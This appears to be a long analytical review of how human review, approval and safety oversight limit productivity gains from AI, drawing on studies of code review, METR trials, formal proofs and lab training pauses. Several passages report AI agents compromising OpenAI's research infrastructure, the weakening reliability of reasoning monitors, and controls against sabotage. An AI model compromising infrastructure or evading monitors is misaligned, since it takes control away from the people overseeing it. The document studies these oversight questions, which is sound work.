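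OpenAI found a similar gap between raw and net speed in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of models on real office work. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. In the main scenario, an expert reviews the model's output, prompts the model again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task herself if no output is good enough.

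When OpenAI announced the test, it claimed that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the paper's own figure for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast when the expert's time spent reviewing and redoing work is included. Reviewing a result takes an expert about 28 per cent as long as producing one, so review time alone limits the gain to 3.6 times. OpenAI calculated the net gains from scenarios, and GPT-5 is now an old model. A newer model should fail less often and come closer to 3.6, but exceeding that limit would require quicker reviews.

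### How much checking is worth doing

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, which depends on how carefully she looks. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask a model for a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time at first, but the brief still contains the two wrong figures, which somebody will have to deal with later.

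To work out how long to check, Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let R be the minutes needed to repair an error she finds, and c the minutes that an error costs later if she misses it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. She should therefore stop when the chance that the draft has an error and she has missed it falls to

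κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, this is 0.85 per cent. If a tenth of the model's drafts contain an error, she should check each for about 12 minutes. If one in a hundred does, she should check each for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of her finished briefs will contain an error. A better model therefore saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until the model's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent. At that point, checking is no longer worth her time. This exact pattern depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that under other curves it holds only roughly or not at all.

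In this calculation, a reviewer who believes that 1 per cent of drafts contain errors, when 10 per cent do, saves about 12 minutes on each draft but ends up losing 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, giving it nine figures in each brief to check against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model made errors ten times less often than it did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment doesn't directly show how people behave, though they face the same temptation to check less.

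People also have to check many of a model's drafts to find out whether it is accurate enough to use without review. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.85 per cent, someone has to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At half an hour each, that takes 176 hours.

### Why review queues grow suddenly

A reviewer who handles many people's work also has a queue. Suppose she can clear ten changes a day on average, and changes arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

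1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Changes arriving each day | Average time for each | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

If a reviewer can check 10 changes a day, an increase in arrivals from 9 to 9.9 a day makes each change take ten times as long to get through review, because she can't save unused time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. After a burst of 10 extra changes, she needs about 10 days to catch up at the lower rate and about 100 at the higher one. If 12 changes arrive every day, the queue grows by two a day.

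The formula assumes that review times vary widely and that the reviewer works at a constant average pace. If review times varied less, waits would be shorter, but they would still rise steeply as the reviewer neared full capacity. Real reviewers may speed up by reading less carefully.

Some projects already have far more changes than they can review. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review). Many will be too out of date to use by the time someone reads them. Another project, Pi, limits its queue by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

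### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review under pressure comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The data included logs of who used AI coding tools, when and how much.

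Early users of AI were already unusually productive, so a simple comparison with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. The study instead compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" because people start at different times.

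The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. The effect began with a jump of about 12 per cent and grew as developers used the tools more. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

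The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

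Human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. It seems that people had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and that most of the extra work got a quick approval, an automated review or both.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the company fell in 2026, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge.

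Despite this, the available measures of quality stayed broadly flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written code, but their new features increased by nearly the same amount. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code, and the company may have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written.

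The productivity estimate is also uncertain. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and two stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The company paid for AI tools without token limits and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

Under the company's old rules, human review would probably have limited its output. The company eased that limit by accepting less review. Its experience shows that a company can get past the bottleneck, but not how much the lost review was worth.

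### What reviewers report

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there, collected in July and August 2026. Among developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Almost half said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 per cent said they did so less often.

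The problem is partly the state of the submitted code. Respondents more often met changes that were too large, and authors who couldn't explain what they had submitted. One interviewee was left to direct an author's agent and tried to coach it through review comments, but the attempt eventually failed.

Nearly everyone at the company had some experience of AI review. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78 per cent said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it made them faster. Yet users found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review, but it does suggest that the tools hadn't removed the bottleneck. Only about 9 per cent of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely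 to reply.

Better preparation by authors could save reviewers time. Asked which organisational changes had helped most, developers in the survey most often chose expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents were willing to review AI-written code if it had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence of testing, and if a person would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do the author's share of the work, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

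Human review of agents' public code on the code-sharing site GitHub became more common, while human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share was close to 14 per cent, about the same as for code by people.

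For 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests in the GitHub data, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such records can show what is changing but not why.

### Why checking is cheaper in some fields

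The time a person needs for checking depends heavily on how much of it a machine can do.

| Field | What a machine can check | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Whether the code passes the tests | Behaviour the tests don't cover, and whether the change was needed |
| Formal mathematics | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement means what it should, and whether the result is new |
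| Ordinary mathematics | Isolated calculations | The whole argument |
| Empirical science | Whether the analysis code runs and passes its tests | The data, the method and the interpretation |

Tests are quick, but they can only catch problems someone thought to test for. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who described an AI-written fix for an email program. The fix solved the reported problem but broke the view people nearly always use to read their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it.

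Formal proofs are much easier to trust. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before, rejecting the proof if any step is wrong, however convincing it looks. A laboratory can therefore generate thousands of attempts and throw away the failures without using anyone's time. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the program would accept, for instance, a theorem that is true only because its conditions contradict each other and it applies to nothing.

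Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary prose, which experts have to check line by line. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians put together to test AI. The Sociable reported that when the organisers tried leading models on the problems, the models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If an expert needed five hours to check each proof, checking all ten would take 50 hours, or 25 for each correct proof.

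The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models entered in the first round together solved perhaps eight of the problems. He said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some proofs cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake buried in a long calculation. The share of bad proofs has probably fallen, since those models are now several generations old, but a rare mistake in a long proof can be just as hard to find.

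In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript by hand, checking all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Lean can greatly reduce that time, but only for results that someone has translated into it. As of November 2026, nobody seemed to have published a count of how many manuscripts had passed outside checks.

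Mathematicians check more than correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes complaints about the academic rigour of ten earlier results from OpenAI's Astra model. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) notes that AI tools often don't credit the ideas they use. Lean can confirm a proof is valid, but it can't detect whether the main idea came from someone else's paper.

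Checking AI work probably takes the most human time in empirical science. Barnes (2026), an astronomer, estimates in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that code an agent writes in minutes can take days or weeks to validate. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but his example shows why validation could take so long. Suppose the second step of an analysis produces a data file that the eighth step uses. If an agent later changes the second step without telling anyone, the final result is out of date, even though a person has already checked both steps.

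Barnes suggests deliberately breaking the code, for example by reversing a "less than" sign, to see whether the tests fail. Agents can do much of this themselves. But he leaves aside the harder problem of whether the results describe the world correctly. In the duplicate-text project, the code might be correct and the difference between the two models might still be due to chance. To find out, the researcher may have to repeat the six-hour training runs several times.

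### The dispute over human code review

Some developers think people should stop reviewing most code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that requiring people to review what agents write is unsustainable, since the queue grows as agents write more, and reviewers start approving code because it looks right. The company then has the delays of human review without its benefits.

Monperrus adds that human review was never very good at finding deep errors in logic. Earlier studies found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the author intended, and that developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 per cent of their time on code review. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then repair a fault as soon as it finds one. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law holds a named person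 responsible. The software company StrongDM goes further, telling its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to Newman and colleagues.

The case rests partly on benchmarks that measure how well agents fix known problems, which is a different task from finding unknown problems in code that looks finished. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 per cent of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

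An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Monperrus accepts this risk and proposes using several agents, ideally based on different models, and merging a change only when they all approve. This works less well the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of bugs. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of bugs get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses are bugs that none of them can detect, about 10 per cent get through, and adding more reviewers like them hardly helps. A human reviewer who misses far more bugs overall could still be useful if she catches some of the bugs that all the AI reviewers miss.

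Anthropic has estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. If human reviewers had already missed those bugs, the estimate is a good reason to add automated review. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, since automated review would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs. The estimate also covers only bugs that caused incidents, not those that human reviewers caught in time and an automated reviewer might have missed.

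Even a very accurate AI reviewer can't take responsibility for a mistake. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that as long as people are accountable for software, they have to understand what they release, which limits how fast they can release it. Partly for this reason, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, both require human review. A company could instead make a manager responsible for the whole system, so that nobody had to read every change, but the manager would need another way to know that the system was safe to release.

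Review is also how many developers learn what their colleagues are building. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study hesitated to automate his reviews because they were his main way of following changes to the product. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and keep documentation up to date instead, though he admits teams could lose informal conversations and would need other ways to train new members. The survey gives each side some support. Most respondents said reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor others, but they were almost evenly split on whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the code.

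## Oversight kept for safety

Checking whether the duplicate-text filter works makes the result more reliable. A laboratory may also require a person to approve the agent's use of the training cluster, even if its code is perfect. That approval is meant to let people notice and stop an agent that does something they didn't want.

As models make fewer mistakes, people can spend less time checking for correctness. But a laboratory may tighten the checks that keep people in control, because a more capable model can do more damage if it goes against its instructions. Some procedures serve both purposes, such as code review, which may catch an accidental bug or sabotage.

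Controls slow research in several ways. An agent that needs approval has to wait for a person. Restricted access can rule out an action, or confine it to a secure system that researchers find harder to use. Monitoring takes little time until it raises an alarm, which somebody then has to investigate. If a monitor flags 2 per cent of 1,000 agent tasks a day and each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend 10 hours a day on alarms, even if every one is false. A pause stops a whole category of work, including tasks that would have gone well.

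### How OpenAI's restrictions affected its research

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

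On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction, requiring Astra, its strongest model, to run in more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have what the company's safety framework calls critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other model classes rose 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

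These three figures imply that OpenAI had initially given the other classes nearly three times as much computing as Astra, because otherwise a 17.2 per cent rise could not have offset that much of the fall. The table sets the total before 7 August at 100.

| Model class | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

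Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment, because conditions changed for only some of the work and no one had planned a study. Within a week, most of the computing that Astra lost had apparently gone to other models, which fits what OpenAI heard from its staff. The July shutdown reduced total activity much more, probably because it affected the environment that all of this training used, so teams had less to switch to.

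The August figures cover only one week and only reinforcement learning. The other classes might have grown anyway, since OpenAI's supply of computing was increasing. The starting point was also unusual, because most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August was used to test safety and security improvements. The 59.2 per cent fall therefore came on top of an earlier cut and was partly a fall in safety testing.

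The effect on progress depends on how useful the replacement work was. If an hour of computing on another model is as valuable as an hour on Astra, the total value of the work falls by 2.3 per cent. If it is half as valuable, the total falls by about 14 per cent. Researchers usually give chips to their most promising projects first, so the replacement work was probably worth less. But methods they develop on a weaker model may later work on Astra, and some of the Astra work may only have been postponed.

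OpenAI concludes that whenever new controls restrict some uses of computing, the computing will shift to other uses, and that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where it goes. Slowing AI research as a whole would therefore require restricting more than the strongest model.

### Pauses since September

OpenAI paused its frontier training again in September after another security incident. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found.

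OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision not to release it to 28 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether these interruptions slowed OpenAI's progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability, and OpenAI keeps an internal version of it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. These figures show no obvious slowdown, but a slowdown could easily be too small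 to see in them. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, the index would be only 1.1 points lower, and the difference might not appear until the delayed models came out.

The pauses may have changed what researchers worked on more than how much they did. OpenAI reported in November that documented safety and alignment work had grown 77 per cent between January and September, with faster growth after the July incident. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.)

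Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay, which is meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

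Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If a laboratory got a new model every 90 days, and each made its research 20 per cent faster than the last, a 14-day wait would reduce the research done in those 90 days by 2.6 per cent, and a 60-day wait would reduce it by 11 per cent. With a 90-day wait, the laboratory would always be working with the previous model.

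### Approval without understanding

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that human approval is meaningless as a form of control if the person giving it does not understand the work. They note that on Epoch AI's scale, AI can "lead" a task even if the person who approves the work does not understand it. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

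Part of their evidence comes from people at AI companies, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, didn't work significantly faster.

Bodkin and colleagues also measured human review in 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that do AI work. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The figures for lines and comments per change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

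| Measure | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Share with human review, counting every change equally | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Share with human review, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |

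Review comments per line of code fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level for changes without detected AI use and to 36 per cent for changes with it. Much of the fall comes from changes getting larger, since comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter. Reviewers still have more code to understand, though some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

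The difference in review rates depends on how the repositories are weighted. When every change counts equally, the repositories with the most changes dominate the average, and people review AI-assisted changes less often. When repositories with more regular contributors get more weight, the gap disappears. The lower rate therefore seems to come from repositories that merge a lot of AI-assisted code with relatively few people. The fall in comments is more robust, as it also appears among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study.

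These figures are a limited guide to what happens inside AI companies. Open-source projects work differently, and the study could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so AI probably wrote some of the code in the "no AI" column. Comments are also an indirect measure of understanding, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using such figures only to decide where to look more closely.

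They propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose an important experiment, component or change and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of about 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if the field as a whole doesn't know.

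In a fictional example from the paper, a team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model on. The team leader describes the design well but wrongly assumes that runs which stop early drop out of the ranking. The software fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

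After a failure, the team would have to pause development of that piece of work, and the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it, until the team showed that it understood the work. Repeated failures could cost a whole unit its permission to release anything. If a share p of a laboratory's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

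1 − (1 − p)^n

If each audit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, 22 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150, or roughly seven laboratory staff hours per audit.

The meetings would therefore take little time, but preparing for them could take much more. Since staff wouldn't know which work the auditors would choose, they would have to understand all of it. A team that could approve ten agent-run projects a month, but properly understand only four, would have to slow down to four or add people. No frontier laboratory has tried the audits, so nobody knows how much staff time they would take or how reliable they would be.

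### Whether to keep the limit

Some people see oversight as a condition for continuing research at all. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Laboratories often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes while it works, and Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable. If he is right about the bottleneck, better monitoring would speed up research by letting laboratories continue where they would otherwise have to stop. The July incident supports this view, since a security failure halted much of OpenAI's training.

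Pachocki also argues that people may soon need much smarter models to build defences against dangerous AI, which is a reason to move fast. Kahn considers this argument circular, because the proposed remedy for the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Despite this case for speed, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On this view, a laboratory would be wrong to remove every delay even if all its results were correct. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards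 are still badly inadequate and that its own race to build superintelligence pushes others to race too.

A more pessimistic view is that oversight slows companies down, and that they will drop it to keep up with their rivals. Amodei writes in his second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even six weeks is therefore a substantial delay. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to the same competitive pressure.

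The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept delays for safety, but outsiders can't easily tell how much time the companies lost. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. A rival that can't verify a pause has less reason to match it. Amodei wants the law to require safety testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit such evaluators, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither company has committed to testing whether its staff understand what they approve.

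## From faster tasks to finished results

If review, approval or some other slow step limits AI-assisted work, the gain from AI should be smaller for a finished product than for a single task. Researchers have measured gains at several stages from task to product, mostly in software, where each stage leaves a record.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known measurement of single tasks is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had high quality standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.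 A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists had forecast a 39 per cent reduction, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

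The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't raise their measured output by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing more code. With AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected the work to take. Counting lines per hour worked would have shown a productivity gain of roughly 24 per cent for the same tasks.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for the model and reviewed its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took 4 per cent of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9 per cent. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing and cleaning up. Without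 those minutes, the task would still take about 103 minutes.

Most of the slowdown would therefore have remained even if the model had responded instantly. The AI's unreliability probably contributed, since developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

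### Later measurements with newer tools

The models used in the first trial are now several generations old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, probably because METR wrote the time saving as a speedup of minus 18 per cent.

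METR considers the new data very weak evidence, mainly because people who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. The pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6 per cent and reaches about 20 per cent under assumptions that deliberately favour large gains.

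Larger estimates come from tasks that people chose to give to AI. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they did the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with it as without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on their real productivity gain, because people use agents most where agents save the most time.

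In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, someone uses AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly needs one. The gain can therefore shrink even before a reviewer or customer sees the work.

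Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

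### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain through successive stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that take an assignment and return a finished pull request.

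To find out when each developer started using a tool, they combined Microsoft's confidential records of its Copilot products with traces that other tools leave in public projects, such as the distinctively named file from which Claude Code reads its instructions. They then paired each user with a developer who never adopted the tool but had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. The comparison developer's data came from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately, which would have hidden part of AI's effect.

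For each pair, Demirer and colleagues compared how output changed over the next 30 weeks. Developers may adopt a new tool because they expect a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's estimated effect. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools.

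| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the numbered versions that developers publish, rose by only 30 per cent. The older tools show the same pattern. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228 per cent, commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.

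Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. This is a tighter bottleneck than in Jones's main case, where the elasticity is 0.5. If 1 per cent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a per cent, unlimited code would double that output at an elasticity of 0.5 but raise it by only 26 per cent at 0.25.

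The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but developers can use the time they save on coding for review and releases. The elasticity of 0.25 also isn't separate evidence of a bottleneck, because Demirer and colleagues calculated it from the shrinkage. If something other than a bottleneck caused part of the shrinkage, the true elasticity is higher.

Some of the shrinkage may arise because the commit and release figures cover different people. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to leave out anyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the commit comparison included 57,377 users, but the release comparison included only 7,335. AI raised commits more for less active developers. If people who publish releases are more active than the rest, as seems likely, their commits probably rose by less than the average.

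### From releases to users

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the additional software. They collected monthly data on new products in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. Since mid-2025 the number of new products has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, risen mildly in Google's and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new products in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't risen in any of the four.

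Even if total use stays the same, more products could benefit people if each user found something that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues found little support for this, because a growing share of new products fail to reach even a modest audience. The new products may be poor, or good ones may need longer than three months to find users, and the data don't show which. This part of the study also has no comparison group, so it shows that use stayed level while AI tools spread, but not what would have happened without them.

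### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies also report smaller gains when they measure progress rather than code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

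Anthropic's estimate for overall progress was lower still. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and the company's tests of it, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of its progress (quoted in Kwa, 2026). It described the gains as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this estimate. The estimate also predates most of the rise in the share of research that Claude leads, so it may no longer hold.

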